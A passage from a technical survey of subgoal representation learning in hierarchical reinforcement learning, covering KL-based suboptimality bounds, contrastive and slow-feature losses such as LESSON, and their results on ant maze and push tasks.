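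They compare K with the true next-state distribution P using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(P/K) over outcomes drawn from P. Its unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. Claim 2 in the paper covers c = 1 and requires a KL divergence of at most ε²/8 for every state and action. Claim 4 covers any c and applies the same limit to the weighted average over the c steps. The earlier bounds then hold, provided that the worker maximizes a modified reward:

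r = −D(φ(s′), g) + log ρ(s′) − log P_π(s′ | s).

P_π(s′ | s) is the probability that the worker's behavior π leads to s′ from s, the state in which the manager chose g. The second term favors states that are common under ρ, and the third favors behaviors with less predictable outcomes. With these terms, maximizing the reward is the same as minimizing the KL divergence from the worker's outcomes to the distribution that K assigns to the subgoal.

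If the manager wants behavior π and issues η(s, π), the worker therefore finds a behavior at least as close to K as π is. Two behaviors close to K must be close to each other. Pinsker's inequality makes this precise by limiting total variation to √(KL/2). With this form of the inequality, a KL limit of ε²/2 would be enough for the same result, so the claims have some slack.

The modified reward changes what the worker learns in two ways. If outcomes are certain, the third term is zero, and the worker gets more reward for reaching the more common of two states in the same preimage, whereas the plain distance reward would treat them alike. The modified reward also gives the last step an extra weight of 1/(1 − γ), or 100 when γ = 0.99, so it rewards almost only the final state. Claims 2 and 4 do not cover a worker trained on plain distance at every step, as in HIRO, but the two theorems do,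 because they place no condition on how the worker learned Ψ.

### How small the error has to be

Two policies differ in return by at most 2R_max/(1 − γ), so the bound is informative only if ε is below (1 − γ^c)/γ. The table gives the limits for γ = 0.99.

| Steps per subgoal, c | Weight on the last state | ε must be below | KL limit, ε²/8 | KL limit with the slack removed, ε²/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
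| 1 | 100% | 0.010 | 0.000013 | 0.00005 |
| 10 | 91% | 0.097 | 0.0012 | 0.0047 |
| 50 | 61% | 0.40 | 0.020 | 0.080 |

This is a strict requirement. Suppose the ant's final position in a corridor 8 units wide is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5 units. If a prediction has the right standard deviation but its mean is off by 0.024 units, the KL divergence is 0.0012 nats, and the bound only begins to exclude the worst possible loss. For the bound to limit the loss to a tenth of the maximum, ε must be ten times smaller and the KL divergence a hundred times smaller.

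A larger c raises the limits because the manager makes fewer decisions over which errors can compound. But the condition must hold for every 50-step behavior instead of every 10-step one, so the same ε is harder to achieve.

The KL condition also allows φ to discard little information. Suppose outcomes are deterministic, and two behaviors lead from the same state to different states s₁ and s₂ that φ maps to the same point. Then K(s₁)/K(s₂) equals ρ(s₁)/ρ(s₂) for any η. K gives the rarer state a probability of at most 1/2, so the behavior that leads there has a KL divergence of at least ln 2 (about 0.69 nats). If the two behaviors differ only in their final state and c = 10, the weighted average is still at least 0.63, more than 500 times the limit of 0.0012. In a continuous space, a deterministic outcome has an infinite KL divergence from any model that spreads probability smoothly.

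φ can drop a coordinate at no cost in KL divergence only if, once φ(s′) is known, the starting state and the behavior give no more information about that coordinate than ρ does. Random camera noise passes this test. The ant's joint angles do not, because they depend on what the ant has just done, and the position of the block in Ant Push fails for the same reason.

### What the result assumes

Suboptimality measures the return lost by the best possible manager, and a learned manager may do worse. In a deterministic environment with c = 1, using raw states as subgoals gives zero suboptimality, because the manager can specify the exact next state that any action would produce. Yet in Nachum and colleagues' experiments, subgoals made of the whole observation did far worse than x, y subgoals.

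Claims 2 and 4 also require the worker to maximize its reward exactly. Suppose φ and η are perfect, so that K matches every intended behavior, but the worker's weighted average reward falls 0.01 short of the maximum. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation could be as high as √(0.01/2) ≈ 0.07. That is almost three quarters of the 0.097 available at c = 10.

The condition has to hold for every state and every behavior, including behaviors the task doesn't require, such as somersaults in a maze. The proof uses the condition only for the behaviors that the optimal manager would choose, averaged over the states in which it would choose them. A designer who knew these would already have solved the task, so the theorem assumes the worst-case condition instead.

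The KL condition does not depend on the reward function, so a φ that satisfies it is good for any task in the same environment whose reward depends only on the state. However, φ must then preserve effects that the current task may not need. Position-only subgoals violate the condition because they merge different poses, but they still work very well in the ant mazes, so violating the condition is weak evidence against a subgoal space.

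Total variation also ignores how far apart two states are. If outcomes are deterministic, stopping a millimeter from the intended state counts as just as complete a mismatch as stopping in another room. STAR's regret bound avoids this by measuring distance, but it has to assume that the task reward is the negative of the distance to the goal.

The restriction to rewards that depend only on the state matters when a robot's reward penalizes energy use. Two behaviors may pass through the same positions with different motor torques, so matching the states would not limit the difference in energy penalty. The theory also treats s as the full state, so in Ant Push the bound does not cover the return lost because the hierarchy does not observe the block.

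### Older bounds for merging states

Researchers had studied the cost of merging states long before they applied the idea to subgoals. In 2006, Li, Walsh and Littman organized earlier work into five kinds of exact state abstraction, which merge states only if they agree on some quantity, such as the optimal return of each action. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, extended this to states that are merely similar. If merged states differ by at most ε in the optimal return of every action, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the loss is at most

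2ε / (1 − γ)².

This criterion takes the task into account. In one test environment, a grid 10 cells high and 4 cells wide, the agent earns a reward only for reaching the top row. All the cells in a row have the same optimal returns, so an exact abstraction can merge them and reduce 40 states to 10 without loss. But computing optimal returns requires solving the task first.

Merging states with similar rewards and transitions avoids this, but the bound is much looser. It is 2ε(1 + γ(n − 1))/(1 − γ)³, where n is the number of original states. With γ = 0.99 and only 100 states, the bound is uninformative unless ε is below about 0.0000005.

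Actual losses need not grow smoothly with ε. In a taxi task with γ = 0.95, Abel and colleagues could merge some states without losing any return when ε was between 0.02 and 0.025, but the return dropped sharply at larger values. They attribute the drop to the task having a goal, since the agent earns nothing once the abstraction loses a detail needed to reach it. A subgoal space that omits an essential detail could also cause a sudden drop in return.

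These bounds do not transfer directly to subgoals. In Abel and colleagues' setting, the policy receives only the merged state as input, so it must act the same way in all states that φ merges. A manager and worker usually still receive different inputs in those states. Merging two states can therefore reduce return in one setting but not in the other.

### A tighter way to count errors

Part of the looseness comes from how the proof adds up errors. The simulation lemma, a standard result, bounds the error in predicted return when a model of the environment is slightly wrong. The usual proof adds another ε of misplaced probability at every step, so over a long horizon the total exceeds 1. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, instead track how much the model's distribution overlaps with the true one. After t steps the overlap is at least (1 − ε)^t,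 so the misplaced probability never exceeds 1.

The same argument works for subgoals. If the total variation is at most ε at each of the c steps, and not only on average, then

SubOpt(Ψ) ≤ 2γR_max ε / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ^c(1 − ε))).

The only change from the earlier bound is the factor (1 − ε) in the denominator, which keeps the result below the largest possible loss. The table compares the two bounds for γ = 0.99, as percentages of that loss.

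| c | ε | Bound that adds errors | Bound that tracks overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 99% | 50% |
| 10 | 0.01 | 10% | 9% |
| 10 | 0.05 | 52% | 35% |
| 10 | 0.10 | Over 100% | 53% |
| 50 | 0.10 | 25% | 22% |
| 50 | 0.40 | Over 100% | 62% |

For c = 1, no smaller bound is possible under the same assumptions, because the ledge example reaches it exactly. Lobel and Parr use a similar pair of states to prove that their own bound is tight. For longer subgoals, the improvement is small when ε is small, and a designer would want a small ε. Better counting also does not remove the requirement to preserve effects that the task does not need.

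### Bounds that ask for less

One way to relax that requirement is to consider only moves between regions and the reward collected on the way. Cipollone, Iocchi and Leonetti (2025), in *Realizable Abstractions*, start from a φ that divides the states into N blocks and a high-level model of the moves between them. For each command in a block, some worker policy must come close to what the model promises, from every state through which the agent can enter. It may fall short by at most α in reward and β in the discounted frequency of reaching each other block. With γ̄ as the discount factor of the high-level model, the loss is at most

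(α(1 − γ̄) + βN) / ((1 − γ)²(1 − γ̄)).

The model must also be optimistic, meaning that it never predicts less than a worker policy could achieve. Otherwise, a model that predicted worker policies could achieve nothing would pass the test.

Under this condition, an ant may enter the next block in any pose from which it can still carry out the next command and collect the expected reward. The number of original states does not appear in the bound, so the state space can be continuous.

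The condition can still rule out a division into blocks. In an example from Cipollone and colleagues, one entrance to a block is 11 steps from the exit and another is 21. With γ = 0.95, reaching the exit is worth 0.57 from the first entrance and 0.34 from the second, so no single promised value fits both. The high-level model may take the previous block into account, but that does not help if both entrances are reached from the same block.

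The bound is also informative only when β is small. With γ = 0.99, γ̄ = 0.9, ten blocks and no shortfall in reward, β must be below 0.0001, about 1% of the largest value the discounted frequency can take. Their learning algorithm can correct promised rewards that are too high, but it takes φ as given.

Another way to ask for less is to limit the behaviors that matter. Rodriguez-Sanchez and Konidaris (2024), in *Learning Abstract World Models for Value-preserving Planning with Options*, assume that the agent already has a fixed set of skills. Their φ only has to retain enough information to predict where each skill will lead and whether it can start. If the squared errors in predicted transitions and rewards are at most ε_T and ε_R, the predicted return of a skill is off by at most

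(√ε_R + γV_max √ε_T) / (1 − γ),

where V_max is the largest possible return.

They tested this on an ant with eight skills for walking in different directions. The learned φ kept mainly the ant's position and torso orientation, although it had enough capacity for the whole observation. Exact joint angles are not needed to predict where the ant will end up if it can only walk in eight directions. Under Nachum and colleagues' condition, which covers all behaviors, φ would have to keep the joint angles.

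This is difficult to apply to a manager and worker because the worker's skills come from a reward based on φ, so they are not available when the designer has to choose φ. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) starts similarly, taking a state abstraction as given, and proves that four classes of options tied to it have bounded loss. The result extends to more than two levels if the value function changes smoothly between levels and each level can express a rich enough set of policies.

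*Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Vereecken, Dickens and Russo, 2026; work completed in 2021) offers a different criterion. It describes a state by predictions of "outcomes", features of the environment that matter to rewards but are not specific to one task, and treats states with the same predictions as equivalent. The designer has to decide which features could matter, but does not need to know each task's reward function.

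Vereecken and colleagues prove that such an abstraction allows optimal transfer between tasks in which reacting to the state has no advantage over following a fixed plan. They also prove that one abstraction can allow a strictly better policy than another only if it separates at least two states that the other merges. Separating such states does not guarantee a better policy, because some distinctions do not affect the best achievable return. Their theorem does not quantify the loss, and like Abel and colleagues' bounds, it concerns policies whose only input is the abstract state.

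## Training a representation on the suboptimality bound

No one can check the KL condition for every state and behavior, but the same divergence, averaged over recorded experience, can serve as a training loss. Nachum and colleagues used this loss to train φ while the manager and worker were still learning.

### The loss

Each update uses a state s_t from the replay buffer, the c actions a that followed it, and some unrelated states.

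1. η takes s_t and a, and outputs a point in the subgoal space.
2. The update pulls φ(s_{t+k}) toward that point, where s_{t+k} is one of the c states that followed.
3. It pushes φ(s̃) away from the point, where s̃ is a random state from the buffer.

For one value of k, the loss is

L_k = D(φ(s_{t+k}), η(s_t, a)) + log E[exp(−D(φ(s̃), η(s_t, a)))],

where E averages over the random states s̃. The total loss adds up L_1 to L_c with the theorem's weights. At c = 10 the last state carries 91% of the weight, so φ mostly learns to represent where the agent will be ten steps later.

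The first term is a prediction error. The second grows when random states are close to the predicted point. A random state at that point contributes 1 to the average, while one at distance 5 contributes 0.007, so the second term acts mainly on nearby states.

Without the second term, φ could map every state to the same point and reduce the loss to zero. The table shows the second term's effect, using plain distance as D and four random states.

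| Version of φ | Distance of the state that followed | Distances of the random states | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every state at one point | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Space shrunk by half | 0.25 | 0.15, 1.5, 3, 5 | −1.00 |
| Original space | 0.5 | 0.3, 3, 6, 10 | −1.12 |
| Space stretched to double | 1 | 0.6, 6, 12, 20 | −0.98 |

The collapsed space now has the highest loss, and the original scale has a lower loss than half or double that scale. The loss therefore influences the scale of φ as well as its shape. This is useful because the manager's subgoals have a fixed range. Nachum and colleagues gave φ two outputs and let the manager request a change of up to 10 in each.

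### Contrastive prediction and mutual information

Contrastive predictive coding, a 2018 method for learning features from sequences, also trains a network to tell the true future from random samples. It scores φ(s_{t+k}) against φ(s_t) with an inner product and leaves out the actions. Nachum and colleagues include the actions and score with D, the distance also used in the worker's reward.

Both methods are linked to mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If the random states have the same distribution as s_{t+k}, then

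average KL(P‖K) = I(s_{t+k}; s_t, a) + average L_k.

A KL divergence cannot be negative, so −L_k is on average a lower bound on the information that the state and actions carry about the future. The information term doesn't depend on φ, so it doesn't affect training. But its value is usually unknown, so a designer cannot tell from the loss how close the KL divergence is to the theorem's limit.

*Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?* (Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) gives a four-state example of why leaving out the actions can matter. Two of the states lead to the same pair of next states but need opposite actions to reach the one with the reward. If the recorded policy picks both actions equally often, merging the two states does not lower an objective that leaves out the actions. A policy that sees only the merged states then earns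 half the optimal return. In a hierarchy, the worker would still see the full state, but the manager could no longer tell it which of the two merged states to reach.

### The worker reward in practice

The theorem's worker reward contains log ρ(s′) and log P_π(s′ | s), which are normally unknown. Once K predicts P well, φ and η supply an estimate of their difference. The reward becomes

r = −D(φ(s_{t+k}), g) + D(φ(s_{t+k}), η(s_t, a)) + log E[exp(−D(φ(s̃), η(s_t, a)))].

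The first term is the usual distance reward. The second rewards the worker for ending up away from the point that η predicts from its actions, which favors behavior with less predictable outcomes. The third rewards actions whose predicted outcome lies near many states in the buffer.

The third term can be large. Suppose η predicts perfectly, 10% of the buffer's states lie at the predicted point, and the rest are far away. The term is then ln 0.1 ≈ −2.3. If only 1% lie there, it is about −4.6. The worker therefore gets more reward for reaching the more familiar place, as long as that place is less than 2.3 units farther from the subgoal. This term should make it harder for the manager to send the ant somewhere new.

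In practice, the estimate is also unreliable until φ and η have trained, and the reward at step k depends on all c actions, including those the worker takes after step k. A learned space can work without the extra terms. In *Learning Subgoal Representations with Slow Dynamics*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2021) trained φ with a different loss, rewarded the worker only with the negative distance to the subgoal, and solved several of the same tasks.

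### Where training departs from the theorem

The theorem limits the worst KL divergence over all states and behaviors, while the loss averages the divergence over the buffer. If φ merges two important outcomes, such as the two results of a push, the divergence there might be 0.63. If this happens in one of every thousand sampled situations, it adds only 0.00063 to the average. At c = 10, that is about half the limit, but the divergence of 0.63 is far above the limit.

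The theorem also allows behaviors that react to what happens, but η takes a fixed list of c actions as input, so the guarantee holds at best relative to fixed action sequences.

On a noisy robot, the recorded actions cause a further problem because the worker chose them while reacting to what happened. If the robot slipped and the worker corrected its balance, the recorded actions include the correction, which gives η information about the slip. η's prediction will then look more accurate than it would for actions chosen in advance. This problem doesn't arise in a simulator where the state and actions fully determine what happens next.

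φ learns from the states the current hierarchy has visited, which early in training may cover only a small part of the maze. Nachum and colleagues tested one version of this problem by collecting data with a manager that chose subgoals at random. The learned space still came close to x and y position in Ant Maze.

### Six subgoal spaces compared

Nachum and colleagues compared six spaces on a maze with a point mass, on the ant tasks, and on versions with image observations. Each run lasted 10 million steps, and they plotted the median of 10 trials.

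| Space | How they obtained φ |
|---|---|
| x, y position | Picked by hand, as an oracle |
| Variational autoencoder (VAE) | Compress the observation into a short code from which a second network can reconstruct it |
| Embed to Control | Learn a similar code in which actions have locally linear effects |
| End-to-end | Train φ with the gradients of the manager's objective |
| Whole observation | Use the observation unchanged |
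| Suboptimality loss | Train φ and η with the loss above |

Outside the point-mass tasks, only the suboptimality loss came near the oracle. Most of the other spaces led to no progress at all.

Poor early data cannot fully explain the failures of the VAE and Embed to Control. In a separate test, Nachum and colleagues learned two-dimensional spaces from the experience of an already trained policy and plotted one trip through the ⊃-shaped maze in each space. With the suboptimality loss, the plotted path had the same ⊃ shape, even when φ received images instead of coordinates. The VAE and Embed to Control did not recover this layout. The images contain enough information to recover it, because each covers 40 × 40 units around the ant, so the pattern of walls depends on where the ant is.

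The learned space also transferred to other tasks. Nachum and colleagues froze a φ learned on Ant Maze and used it to train new policies on a reflected maze and on Ant Push. The policies performed well on both. This fits the theory, because the condition on φ doesn't involve the task reward. But x and y position suits all three tasks, so the test doesn't show how well φ would transfer to a task that needs different features.

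### Why reconstruction can keep the wrong features

A VAE's training objective penalizes errors in reconstructing every reading, whether or not the task needs that reading. Nachum and colleagues attribute the VAE's poor results to this, since much of what the ant observes is irrelevant to the task. They also tried β-VAEs, which add an adjustable weight to the VAE's objective, but these did not perform well outside the point-mass task either.

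Suppose a code can hold only one number. The ant's position has a standard deviation of 5 units, and eight joint velocities, each with a standard deviation of 3, rise and fall together as the ant walks. Storing the position reduces the squared error by 25. Storing the phase of the stride could reduce it by up to 8 × 9 = 72, so the VAE would store the phase. If the designer measured the velocities in revolutions per second instead of radians per second, the 72 would become 1.8 and the VAE would store the position.

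Mutual information doesn't depend on units, and it counts only once the information shared by eight readings that move together. If a coordinate is spread evenly over a range and η can predict it to within a smaller window, it carries ln(range/window) nats about the future. Position along the 48-unit path, predictable to within a 2-unit window, carries ln 24 ≈ 3.2 nats. Stride phase, predictable to within a quarter of a cycle, carries ln 4 ≈ 1.4 nats. If the representation had room for only one number, the contrastive loss would favor position.

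By the same calculation, a clock that counts 500 steps carries ln 500 ≈ 6.2 nats. It is also perfectly predictable, so the objective strongly rewards encoding it in φ even though the worker cannot affect it. Rakelly and colleagues point out more generally that a representation trained to predict the future may retain anything predictable, including details that no task needs. As with raw goals, the designer should remove clocks first.

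Training a representation to reconstruct images can also make its distances misleading. *Stabilizing Contrastive RL* (2023) interpolated linearly between the codes of a starting image and a goal image in a robot task with a block and a drawer. In the VAE's space, the intermediate images were realistic, but the object moved without the robot touching it. In the contrastive space, the arm first moved away from its final position to move the object. A worker rewarded for reducing its distance to the goal in the VAE's space could therefore get more reward for moving toward an image that looks like the goal than for starting the movement that leads there.

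Reconstruction can still suit some sensors. *Combining Reconstruction and Contrastive Methods for Multimodal Representations in RL* (2023) reports that reconstruction captures distractions in images, but its method lets the designer choose between reconstruction and a contrastive loss for each sensor.

### Whether the bound explains the result

The experiments are good evidence that the loss works on these tasks, but weak evidence that the bound is the reason. Nachum and colleagues report task success rather than the size of ε, which cannot be determined from the loss alone.

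A two-number φ that closely tracks position almost certainly violates the KL condition, just as subgoals given as x, y coordinates do, so the guarantee has little bearing on these runs.

The exact form of the loss may not matter much either. Nachum and colleagues tested variants closer to contrastive predictive coding, and several performed similarly as long as they used a distance. Replacing the distance with an inner product made the results worse.

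A simpler explanation is that an ant's position predicts its future better than any other pair of numbers, and the task reward also depends on position. Training with this loss did capture more than the ant's own position in Ant Block Maze, where φ responded more strongly to the block. Still, a stricter test would use a task that depends on something small or hard to predict, such as whether a cup is upright.

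Later work supports learning the subgoal space but not this objective. Li and colleagues reran the published code and found that the method explored more slowly than their own. They also describe its optimization as complicated. *Probabilistic Subgoal Representations for Hierarchical Reinforcement learning* (2024) reports that three methods with learned spaces clearly outperformed one with a predefined space, though the methods also differed in other ways.

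### Contrastive methods since 2022

*Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses a closely related loss without a manager. One network encodes a state and a single action, like η, and another encodes the goal, like φ. Their inner product estimates how likely the agent is to reach the goal later, and the policy learns to choose actions with a high score. On a robot pushing task, this approach outperformed a future-state prediction model only when the goal had four or more dimensions.

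*Three Steps at a Time* (Korniak, Dybek and colleagues, 2026) replaced the single action with a sequence, as Nachum and colleagues had done. Sequences of three actions raised the average success rate by 93% on simulated locomotion and navigation tasks. On fixed manipulation datasets, the average gain was 32%, mostly from noisy data. In one group of puzzle tasks, success rose from 9% to 34% with noisy data but hardly changed with clean data.

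Longer action sequences improved the representation, but very long ones hurt the policy. In one cube task, Korniak and colleagues measured how often the network picked the true future state out of a batch. Accuracy was about 4.5 percentage points higher with one action as input than with none, and about 9.5 points higher with thirty. But task success peaked at about 72% with five actions and fell almost to zero with thirty, because the policy also had to output the whole sequence. The worker in Nachum and colleagues' method avoids this problem because it chooses one action at a time, even though η takes c actions as input.

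Contrastive spaces are also being used for subgoals again. *Hyperspherical Contrastive Representations Unlock Planning and Exploration* (Park, Son and colleagues, 2026) places every φ(s) on a sphere and replaces the manager with a formula. The method learns a rotation R that relates a state to the states likely to follow it. It then finds how many rotations bring the goal closest to the current state, and uses that number to estimate how many subgoals the task needs. For example, if the goal is 90 degrees away and each rotation covers 30 degrees, three rotations reach it, so the formula places subgoals at 30 and 60 degrees. The worker pursues the farthest subgoal that it seems able to reach.

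The method learned to build towers of up to eight cubes without rewards or demonstrations. It was the only one of six methods to succeed on every stacking task with a gripper. Contrastive learning without subgoals did about as well on a two-cube tower but worse on taller ones. With a fixed number of subgoals, the agent made little progress on the eight-cube tower. Park and colleagues used simulated state observations, so we don't yet know whether the geometry works as well with images.

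Other recent methods group subgoals by the actions they require instead of the states they lead to. *Exploiting Local Dynamics Regularity for Reusable Skills in Offline Hierarchical RL* (2026) does this with a contrastive loss. In *Abstraction for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Wibault, Goldie and colleagues (2026) learn the subgoal space together with the worker, so that "turn the corner ahead" can mean the same thing at every corner. They justify this with a bound on the error from limited data, in which the manager's share of the error grows with the square root of the number of distinct subgoals. A quarter as many subgoals would halve that share if nothing else changed.

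The action-sufficiency condition that Hyeon and colleagues propose also comes from a KL divergence, but between action distributions. They split the worker's average divergence from the optimal policy into a modeling error, which more training can reduce, and a representation error, the mutual information that their condition requires to be zero. Their theory uses an average from the start, so it is closer to what training optimizes than a worst-case condition is. But the decomposition measures error in the worker's actions and doesn't bound how much return the hierarchy can lose.

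## Training a representation to change slowly

The suboptimality loss requires training a second network, η, that predicts where c actions lead. Training φ to change slowly requires only recorded states and their order. In the ant mazes, this simpler objective also produces a representation close to x and y position, because the body moves slowly across the maze while the legs swing back and forth.

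### Slow feature analysis

Wiskott and Sejnowski (2002), in *Slow feature analysis*, introduced a method for extracting the slowest features of a changing signal. Each feature φᵢ minimizes the average of

(φᵢ(s_{t+1}) − φᵢ(s_t))²

over time, under three constraints. It must have mean 0 and variance 1, and it must be uncorrelated with all slower features. The variance constraint rules out a constant feature and prevents a feature from becoming slower merely by shrinking. The third constraint stops the second feature from copying the first. The method computes many nonlinear functions of the input and then finds the slowest combinations of them, in order of slowness.

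Suppose an ant crosses a maze and returns every 400 steps, while one of its leg angles completes a cycle every 10 steps. If its position and the leg angle both follow sine waves with variance 1, the average squared change per step is about 0.0002 for the position and 0.38 for the angle. Measuring the position in centimeters would not change these values, because the variance constraint removes the unit.

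With c = 20, the leg completes two cycles between manager decisions. A walking ant passes through any requested leg angle about four times in that period, wherever it is going, so requesting an angle does little to specify where the ant should end up. The ant's position changes by only a twentieth of a cycle in the same period. Li and colleagues use this difference in time scales to motivate their 2021 method, LESSON, reasoning that a manager that decides rarely should choose among features that change slowly.

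### LESSON's loss

LESSON samples triplets from the replay buffer, each consisting of a state, the next state and the state c steps later. It trains φ to minimize

L = ‖φ(s_t) − φ(s_{t+1})‖² + max(0, m − ‖φ(s_t) − φ(s_{t+c})‖²).

The first term pulls adjacent states together, and the second pushes apart states separated by c steps until their squared distance reaches the margin m.

For example, let c = 20 and m = 1. The ant walks 0.1 units per step along x. One of its leg angles is 0 at first, 0.5 after one step and 0.1 after 20 steps. The table compares five versions of φ, each with a single output.

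| φ | Values at steps 0, 1 and 20 | Pull | Push | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| x/4 | 0, 0.025, 0.5 | 0.0006 | 0.75 | 0.7506 |
| x/2 | 0, 0.05, 1 | 0.0025 | 0 | 0.0025 |
| x | 0, 0.1, 2 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Leg angle | 0, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.99 | 1.24 |

Without the push, the constant φ would have the lowest possible loss. Multiplying the leg angle by 10 would satisfy the push but raise the pull to 25.

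The margin also sets the scale of the space. Here x/2 has the lowest loss because it moves exactly 1 unit in 20 steps. If the loss subtracted the whole squared distance, with no margin, it would be 0.01 − 4 = −3.99 for x and −15.96 for 2x, so training could lower it without limit by scaling up φ.

LESSON updates φ and the worker at every time step. Li and colleagues found that freezing φ after 200,000 to 1 million steps hurt performance on Ant Push with images. They explain that φ generalizes only to places near those the agent has visited, so it needs to keep learning as the agent explores further.

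### The exploration theorem

Li and colleagues support the loss with a theorem about a simpler problem, in which a designer selects k of the state's features as subgoal coordinates. The task gives no reward, so the manager picks subgoals at random. They prove that the k slowest features give the best exploration, as measured by the KL divergence between a very wide normal distribution, equally wide in every feature, and the distribution of states that the agent visits.

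The proof compares how far each feature moves in c steps. A feature outside the subgoal space moves by a random amount between −rᵢ and rᵢ, with variance rᵢ²/3. For a selected feature, the manager draws a target displacement between −r_g and r_g, and the worker gets as close to it as possible. If r_g is larger than rᵢ, some targets are out of reach, and the worker moves the full distance rᵢ toward them. This raises the variance to rᵢ² − 2rᵢ³/(3r_g). If r_g is smaller than rᵢ, the targets span a narrower range than random movement would, and the variance falls to r_g²/3.

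| Largest movement, rᵢ | Variance if not selected | Variance if selected, with r_g = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.93 |
| 5 | 8.3 | 16.7 |
| 20 | 133 | 33 |

Under this measure, selecting the slower feature (rᵢ = 1) is better than selecting the faster one (rᵢ = 5), even though the faster one adds more variance. This is because the KL divergence contains a term R²/σ² for each feature, where R is the width of the desired distribution and σ² is the feature's variance, and this term is largest for the feature that moves least. If these two features make up the whole state and R = 100, the divergence is about 5,900 with the slow feature selected and 15,300 with the fast one.

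### What the theorem assumes

The result depends on the units, because "slow" means a small absolute change per step and the desired distribution has the same width in every feature. If a designer records position in millimeters instead of meters, position changes by 1,000 times as much per step and may count as the fastest feature. Slow feature analysis avoids this problem through its variance constraint. Under the theorem, a sensor whose reading changes by at most 0.01 would also rank ahead of the ant's position, even though tripling that sensor's variance doesn't bring the agent to any new place.

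Its other assumptions fit the ant tasks unevenly.

- Features are independent of each other. The ant cannot change its x position without moving its legs, and the block moves only when the ant pushes it.
- Every c-step move follows the same distribution, wherever the agent is. Walls violate this.
- Transitions are deterministic. This is reasonable in a simulator but not on a physical robot.
- The worker is optimal and can control every selected feature. Early in training, when the agent most needs to explore, the ant cannot yet walk.
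- The manager chooses at random. This stops being true once it learns from the task reward.

### Evidence from a chain and the ant tasks

Li and colleagues tested exploration on a chain of 64 states. The agent moves one state forward or backward, and each action has a 10% chance of moving it the opposite way. It observes its state number in binary, so the lowest bit flips with every successful move, while the highest flips only between states 31 and 32. A worker told to flip the lowest bit therefore needs only one step, but one told to flip the highest bit may have to cross half the chain.

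Over 20 runs without task reward, the agent explored the chain most efficiently with LESSON's one-number φ and least efficiently with the lowest bit. A randomly selected bit and a φ trained with the suboptimality loss fell in between. The chain violates two of the theorem's assumptions because its actions are noisy and its bits change together, so slow features can help even when the proof does not apply.

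On Ant Maze, LESSON reached a success rate of 100% after 1.5 million steps, more than twice as fast as the method based on the suboptimality bound. It also reached high success rates on the image versions of Ant Maze and Ant Push. In Ant Push, its two-dimensional space closely resembled x and y position, and the manager learned to send the ant left before it pushed the block.

These runs compare whole systems, so the loss may not explain the entire gap. LESSON's manager chose a subgoal every 20 steps in most ant tasks and every 50 in Ant Push. Li and colleagues report that the average one-step change in φ on Ant Maze was 0.17 for LESSON and 0.37 for the older method. But they did not put the two spaces on a common scale, so a φ with smaller outputs would look slower.

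To test transfer, they initialized φ and the worker with weights from Ant Maze or Ant Push, then trained the manager from scratch in a larger four-room maze. The agent learned faster and reached better final performance than without transfer. Transfer from Ant Push to Ant Fall gave the same benefits. All of these tasks involve reaching positions, as in the older method's transfer test.

### Failure with sparse rewards

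In these experiments, a dense reward and training targets drawn from all over the maze helped LESSON explore. The varied targets meant the agent could learn to reach easy places first. *Active Hierarchical Exploration with Stable Subgoal Representation Learning* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) removed both aids. LESSON could not solve the resulting tasks, in which the agent always started in the same place and received a reward of 1 only within 1.5 units of a fixed, distant target.

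They attribute this to the manager having no incentive to try new places. The theorem covers a manager without rewards, but it only ranks subgoal spaces and does not guarantee that random choices will reach the target. With c = 50, the manager makes ten choices in a 500-step episode. Even in an open field, ten independent random moves typically leave the agent only √10 ≈ 3.2 move lengths from its start. HESS, the successor method proposed in the same paper, did much better by stabilizing φ and choosing subgoals that were novel and reachable.

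### Two sides of a wall

LESSON's loss constrains only pairs of states that are 1 or c steps apart. On straight stretches of HIRO's Ant Maze, the map φ = (x/2, y/2) from the example satisfies both terms. The loss does not penalize this map for placing the start and the target only 8 units apart in the latent space, although the path between them is 24 units long on the same scale.

Li and colleagues observed the same thing in the spaces that HESS learned with this loss. Latent distance roughly matched the number of steps between nearby states, but the two ends of the ⊃-shaped maze were not far apart in the latent space. The worker reward therefore penalizes detours around walls, just as it does with x and y subgoals.

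*Incorporating Spatial Information into Goal-Conditioned Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Graph Representations* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces G4RL, a method that builds a graph of visited states. It trains an encoder so that the encodings of two states have a large inner product if the agent often moves directly between them. The method uses this inner product as a bonus that rewards the worker for being near its subgoal and the manager for picking a subgoal that is easy to reach.

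Averaged over 20 runs, G4RL improved both HESS and a later method with a learned space on Ant Maze, a sparse-reward version of Ant Maze, and Ant Push. The manager's bonus alone helped more than the worker's bonus alone, especially with sparse rewards. This suggests that most of the gain came from better subgoals rather than from correcting the worker's distance. Without measures to speed it up, G4RL roughly doubled the running time.

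### Fast events that a task needs

An event can have lasting consequences and still count as fast. Suppose a robot's gripper alternates between open and closed every 100 steps, and its arm swings smoothly across a table and back every 200 steps, so both complete a cycle in 200 steps. When both signals are scaled to variance 1, the gripper's average squared change is 0.04 and the arm's is 0.001, because squaring penalizes one large jump more than many small movements. With the same scaling, a button that the robot presses for a single step every 200 steps has an average squared change of about 2, the same as pure noise.

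A φ with few outputs would therefore tend to leave out the grip and the button. It might still include the position of an object the gripper carries, since that position changes smoothly. But, as with the block in Ant Block, the worker would get no useful feedback until the gripper moved the object.

Recent work on manipulation suggests that the representation should keep contacts. *Physics-informed Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning under Hybrid Contact Dynamics* (2026) compared two versions of the lower-level problem in several hierarchical methods. One used the full state, and the other used only the robot's joints and contacts. Learning was generally faster and final success higher with only joints and contacts. That version kept abrupt contact events and left out the object's pose, which typically stays still until the robot touches it, though the comparison was not designed to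 test a slowly changing space.

### Slow features that a task does not need

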